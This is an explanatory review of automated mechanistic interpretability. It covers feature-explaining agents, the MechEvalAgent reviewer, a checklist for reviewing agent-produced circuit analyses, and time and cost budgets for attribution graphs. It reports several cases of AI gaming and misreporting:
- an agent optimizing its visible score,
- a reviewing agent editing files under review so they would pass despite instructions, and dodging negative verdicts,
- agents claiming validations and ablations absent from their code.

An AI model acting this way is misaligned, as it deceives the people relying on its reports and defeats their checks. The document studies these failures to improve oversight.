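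An agent that can see its own score may also start to optimize for it. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to explain single features and let it check its explanations with an automated scorer. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement, without investigating any further. In several runs, it found a correct explanation partway through but later replaced it with a worse one. Early findings got lost in the long transcripts, and the final explanations improved when the agent could save observations and retrieve them before writing.

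The detection test used for scoring sometimes favored less complete explanations. Human experts who accounted for weak activations and exceptions scored 58%, compared with 81% for the agent and 85% for an ordinary labeling pipeline. For a feature that responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", the human explanation covered all three phrases and scored 59%, while the pipeline's explanation mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5%. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to a score that the agent was able to optimize.

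### Using an agent as the reviewer

Agents can do some of the checking. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, which reviews interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. They tested it on 30 projects, of which 10 were agents' replications of known results, 10 were agents' investigations of open questions, and 10 were written by people.

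MechEvalAgent and human experts used the same checklist, covering whether the conclusions match the results, whether someone else can reproduce the results, and whether the findings hold in a new setting. The human experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and another 51 that the experts missed, mostly by running code. Agreement with the experts was above 80%, but it fell to about 45% when the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it.

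People still caught 20 failures that the agent missed. In a study of multilingual instructions, for example, the report gave a neuron a support value of +0.13, which a reader would take as an average over the whole task. A human expert noticed that it came from the translation task alone. The comparison is limited because only one expert reviewed each project, and all three experts co-wrote the paper.

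In early runs, the reviewing agent sometimes edited the files under review so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also tended to avoid negative verdicts by exploiting ambiguities in the checklist. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access to files and monitoring changes. They also ran each review three times and passed an item only if it passed all three. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the same project, Chenhao Tan (2025) acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to evaluate a reviewing agent of this kind.

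### A procedure for the reviewer

The following order puts the cheaper checks first. Each one responds to a failure that researchers have reported.

1. **Ask for the complete record.** Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *MechEvalAgent*, recommend requiring the plan and its revisions, the code, a guide to running it and the final report. The reviewer should also ask for the raw outputs and the abandoned hypotheses, since an agent may have dropped a better explanation along the way. Missing files are a problem in human work too. In one published project on removing concepts from models, Bai and colleagues found no code for two of the reported experiments.

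2. **Read the code behind each test.** In an IOI-style study, an agent reported that it had validated its circuit. Chenhao Tan found that the code only checked whether each component was on a list of permitted components. Other agents reported ablations, experiments that switch a component off, which did not appear in their code. The reviewer should look for the line that changes an activation and the line that measures the effect.

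3. **Compare the conclusions with the numbers.** One agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported its IOI circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The negative sign means that the circuit on its own leaned towards the wrong name. Another agent called a circuit important when removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. The reviewer should ask for a random control and some measure of uncertainty. None of the 20 agent-produced projects that Bai and colleagues reviewed passed the check for error bars or significance tests.

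4. **Rerun the main result from a clean start.** Whoever does this, whether a person or an agent in a new session, should have the plan and code but not the report, because knowing the expected answer makes it easy to reproduce by accident. The rerun should use the full dataset. In a study of acronyms, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the model's, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it. The true result was better than the reported one in this case, but a hidden choice of examples could just as easily have made it worse.

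5. **Find out what the agent already knew.** The reviewer can give the same language model the task and component names, without any results, and ask it to explain the circuit. Claude's recall of the IOI heads shows why this is necessary. If the answer resembles the agent's report, agreement with the literature counts for little, and the reviewer should repeat part of the analysis with altered or relabeled results.

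6. **Test general claims on fresh prompts.** Any description that implies "always" or "only" needs prompts that the agent has not used, including ordinary text. This is how the previous-token head turned out to fit its name only 42% of the time. One successful new example is not enough, although MechEvalAgent's checklist accepts it. The reviewer should set the number of prompts and the required success rate beforehand.

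7. **Repeat the key intervention in a different way.** If the agent patched a component with its output from another prompt, the reviewer can replace it with an average output instead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size found by several algorithms, including ACDC, and tested them on prompts kept out of the search. Scores for how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model sometimes favored the circuit that did worse on the new prompts, and the choice of intervention affected how often this happened. If a component's role depends on one kind of patching, the explanation should state which kind.

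## Hours, costs and a worked budget

Papers on automating circuit analysis usually start from the claim that the manual work takes too long. The published evidence for this consists of only a few estimates, mostly from the people who developed attribution graphs, and none seems to rest on a timed study.

### Where the hours come from

| Time | Who gives it | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
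| Under 10 minutes | Lindsey and colleagues | Spotting key mechanisms in a graph | The team's impression, when the method works |
| 1–2 hours | Lindsey and colleagues | Getting the overall picture, before validation | The same |
| A few hours | Anthropic | Understanding the circuits, on prompts of tens of words | Not explained |
| 1–2 hours | Patel and colleagues | Fully annotating a graph | Cited from Lindsey and colleagues |
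| About 2 hours | Birardi and Paulo | Reading one graph, for an experienced tracer | Cited from a video |
| Several days | Birardi and Paulo | A first manual pass | Birardi's own experience |

The first three estimates date from 27 March 2025 and describe the same project. Anthropic's "few hours" may be longer than the paper's one to two hours because it includes the interventions, but Anthropic does not specify this.

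The figure changed slightly when Patel and colleagues cited it. Lindsey and colleagues had estimated how long it takes to understand the overall picture, which doesn't require labeling every feature. Fully annotating a graph with hundreds of nodes could take longer.

The two-hour figure comes from a panel discussion in the video series *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire host the series. Two of the four panelists, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, were also lead authors on the March 2025 paper, so the video probably restates the earlier estimate rather than providing a second measurement.

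The only figure from outside this group is much higher. Birardi spent several days printing out activations and annotating them by hand for the Dallas graph. This was a first attempt, and Birardi was also looking for patterns that a program could use, so those days are a poor guide to how long a routine analysis takes. But the shorter estimates assume a trained analyst. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface takes some time to learn, and none of the estimates includes that time.

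There seem to be no figures for component circuits. Haklay and colleagues write that earlier analyses typically took substantial time and several researchers, and *ADAG* describes the manual work as extensive, but neither gives the number of hours.

The one to two hours appear to include labeling, grouping and working out the mechanism, but nobody has published how much time each step takes. This makes it hard to predict how much time a pipeline would save. Automatic labels alone would save a lot if labeling takes most of the time, but much less if analysts spend most of it working out what a few important features do together.

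### What the machines cost

Patel and colleagues' pipeline costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph of 40–80 features and about $0.60 for a graph of about 585, which is roughly a tenth of a cent per feature in both cases, including the grouping. The larger graph uses about 728,000 input tokens and 214,000 output tokens.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which describes another pipeline for labeling transcoder features, reports a cost of about $0.0235 per feature. This is about 23 times Patel and colleagues' cost, mainly because the pipeline reads more text. It gives the explainer 40 example texts per feature, where Patel and colleagues use five, and it also scores each label. Scoring uses about 86% of the tokens but only about 58% of the cost at OpenAI's list prices, because a cheaper model does it. Labeling a feature and checking that the label is good therefore costs about 2.4 times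 as much as labeling alone.

The paper reports an average of 4,188 active feature occurrences per prompt in Llama-3.2-1B and 5,190 in Gemma-2-2B. At that price, interpreting all of them would cost up to about $98 per prompt for Llama and $122 for Gemma. The pipeline prunes them to at most 100, which limits the cost to $2.35 per prompt.

These figures cover language model fees but not the computing time needed to build the graph. For Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo report 2–5 minutes through Neuronpedia. Other models can take much longer. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, reports an average of 46 minutes per graph for one model and 23 for another, on a single high-end A100 chip. A hundred graphs of the slower model would occupy that chip for about 77 hours, without supervision. Training a transcoder adds to the cost if no suitable one is available.

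An agent's cost is harder to estimate because the cost of each tool call depends on how much text the agent has to reread. At the average rate of Haklay and colleagues' agent, one pass over the 64 heads of the Entity Tracking circuit would take about 900 tool calls.

### From hours to minutes

The first version of Birardi and Paulo's paper claims that probe prompting reduces the work from hours to minutes, or more exactly from about 2 hours to 10–20 minutes. An appendix lists the running time for one circuit:

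| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Generate the graph | 2–5 |
| Write the probe prompts | 1–3 |
| Measure activations (5 probes, 40 features) | 10–15 |
| Group the features and build the simplified graph | 1 |
| **Total** | **14–24** |

The machine time alone is thus slightly longer than the claimed 10–20 minutes, before counting any human work. The instructions recommend choosing the influence threshold in an interactive display, and they include a step for reviewing the probe prompts and rejecting malformed ones. Someone also has to check the language model's list of proposed concepts. The paper doesn't report how long any of this takes. Since the analyst can do something else while the software runs, the human time could be shorter or longer than 10–20 minutes.

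The comparison also leaves out the time spent developing the rules. Birardi annotated by hand for days to set the thresholds. If this took three eight-hour days, and each later graph takes 15 minutes instead of 2 hours, the rules would save those 24 hours after about 14 graphs. The first version covered only five circuits. Later users can skip this work, unless someone has to adapt the rules by hand, as Birardi did for French.

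The most important omission is validation. The first version had no interventions, so it compared a finished human reading of a graph with automatic groups whose effects nobody had tested. The 2026 version added 44,596 interventions, but its running time of 14–24 minutes explicitly excludes them. The pipeline probably saves a lot of sorting, but the paper does not show that it produces a tested explanation from a prompt in minutes.

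### Hours per useful result

The estimate of one to two hours applies only when the method works. It worked for about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, including all their published case studies. A project budget also has to cover the work on the other three quarters.

With a success rate of one in four, there are on average three failures for each success. If a successful graph takes s hours and a failed one takes f hours, then

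hours per useful result = s + 3f

The team did not report how long it spent on failures. The table uses 1.5 hours for each success, the middle of the range, and three values for f.

| Time spent on each failed graph | Hours per useful result |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 |
| 1.5 hours | 6 |
| 3 hours | 10.5 |

If failures take as long as successes, the range of one to two hours becomes four to eight. The true figure could be lower, because analysts can abandon a graph full of error nodes almost immediately, or higher, because they may spend longer on a confusing graph that looks promising than on a clear one.

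The success rate is a rough guess based on the team's own judgment of what was satisfying. It comes from one model with a very large transcoder, on prompts chosen by people who knew the method. A "useful result" here is only a convincing reading of a graph. If a third of those readings failed when tested, the cost per confirmed result would rise by half, before counting the time spent on the tests.

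The yields of automated systems are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Patel and colleagues' pipeline found the intermediate step on 97 of 100 capital-city questions, but people already knew what that step should be. In the Wikipedia search, which began without a hypothesis, 1,000 graphs led to two finds.

That search was still cheap. At $0.05 per graph, annotating all 1,000 would cost about $50, plus the fees for the judge that selected ten for people to read. If each of those ten took one to two hours to read, each find took 5–10 analyst hours, close to the four to eight hours above. The similarity is partly a coincidence, but it suggests that a cheap filter can make random text about as productive to read as prompts chosen by experts. This yield estimate rests on only two finds, both untested.

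### A budget for 100 graphs

The budget below compares analyzing 100 graphs by hand with using a pipeline and having an analyst review its output. Each graph has about 585 features. Two of the inputs are published estimates, and the others are assumptions:

- **Annotation by hand** takes 1.5 hours per graph, the middle of the published range. This includes reading the graph for a mechanism, and failed graphs take as long as successful ones.
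- **The pipeline** costs $0.60 per graph, as Patel and colleagues report.
- **Review** takes 30 minutes per graph. This is a guess. The analyst has to check the groups, correct the worst mistakes and decide whether the graph suggests a mechanism.
- **Validation** takes 3 hours per hypothesis, also a guess, and 25 of the 100 graphs lead to a hypothesis worth testing.

| | By hand | Pipeline plus review |
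|---|---|---|
| Annotating and reading 100 graphs | 150 hours | 50 hours and $60 |
| Testing 25 hypotheses | 75 hours | 75 hours |
| **Total** | **225 hours** | **125 hours and $60** |
| Per tested hypothesis | 9 hours | 5 hours and $2.40 |

The pipeline reduces annotation hours by two thirds but total hours by only 44%, because it doesn't speed up validation. Even if annotation and review took no time, the project would still need 75 hours. Faster validation would reduce the totals in both columns, but the agents that have attempted it so far were weakest at that step.

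If an analyst's time costs $100 an hour, the $60 hardly matters, because it equals 36 minutes of work. At the higher price in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, labeling and scoring the same 58,500 features would cost about $1,375, or roughly 14 hours of an analyst's time, which is still much less than the 100 hours saved.

The saving depends far more on the guesses about human time, as the next table shows. Each row changes only one assumption.

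| Changed assumption | By hand | Pipeline plus review | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 hours | 125 hours | 44% |
| Review takes 10 minutes per graph | 225 hours | 92 hours | 59% |
| Review takes 1 hour per graph | 225 hours | 175 hours | 22% |
| Validation takes 8 hours per hypothesis | 350 hours | 250 hours | 29% |
| The pipeline leads to 20 extra false hypotheses | 225 hours | 185 hours | 18% |

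The last row may be the most important. A pipeline gives neat names to its groups whether or not the graph explains anything, so some of the 75 failures may look like successes. Testing one takes an analyst another 3 hours, so testing about 33 would use up the entire saving. A reviewer in a hurry is more likely to mistake them for successes, so cutting the review to 10 minutes could lose more time than it saves.

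A pipeline may also miss mechanisms that an analyst would have found. In this budget, even if it produced only 9 good hypotheses instead of 25, it would take about 8.6 hours per tested hypothesis, still slightly less than the manual approach. But this comparison treats all hypotheses as equally valuable. If the pipeline mostly finds steps anyone could have guessed and misses the surprising ones, average time per hypothesis is the wrong measure.

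This budget is for short prompts. Anthropic's figure of a few hours is for prompts of tens of words, while modern models can write thousands of words of reasoning. Patel and colleagues' fees grow roughly in proportion to the number of features, so a pipeline could label a much larger graph for a few dollars, but nobody has estimated how long an analyst would need to review one. Anthropic expects that analyzing such long reasoning will require improvements to the method, and perhaps AI assistance in making sense of the results.

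### Timing the path from behavior to explanation

Hours per graph is an awkward measure because a graph is only a means to an explanation. In a 2025 survey of circuit research by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey suggest instead measuring the time from observing a new behavior in a model to finding and validating a correct hypothesis about it. Researchers could then compare how much different tools speed up the process. Nanda and Lindsey present this as an open question and do not specify how to run such a study.

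The main difficulty is knowing when a hypothesis is correct. One solution is to use models in which researchers have planted the answer. The same survey mentions models trained to keep a single word secret, models with a complex hidden goal, and models trained on false facts. These are good tests of whether an analyst can uncover a model's knowledge or goals. To test circuit analysis, researchers would also need to know the mechanism, which is much harder to plant in a large model.

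A study of this kind would count the failures that current estimates leave out. Suppose five analysts each have up to 8 hours. Three find and validate the right explanation after 2, 3 and 4 hours, and the other two run out of time. The average for the three successes is 3 hours, the sort of figure the field reports now. The median for all five is 4 hours, and 40% of the attempts failed.

The study should also include analysts who don't use attribution graphs. Without a graph, an analyst has to guess a mechanism and then build a test for it, and Lindsey and colleagues point out that the difficulties of these two steps multiply. If each test takes 2 hours and the sixth guess is right, the analyst has spent 12 hours. Lindsey and colleagues believe that tracing a graph takes drastically less time than starting a research project from scratch, but their comparison is with their general experience.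 For a behavior with an obvious explanation, the first guess may be right, and the graph would then save no time.

The study would need different analysts for each tool, all working on the same behavior, because someone who has already found a mechanism can't discover it again. If the analysts also logged when they moved from one step to the next, the study would provide the missing breakdown of hours by step with almost no extra work.
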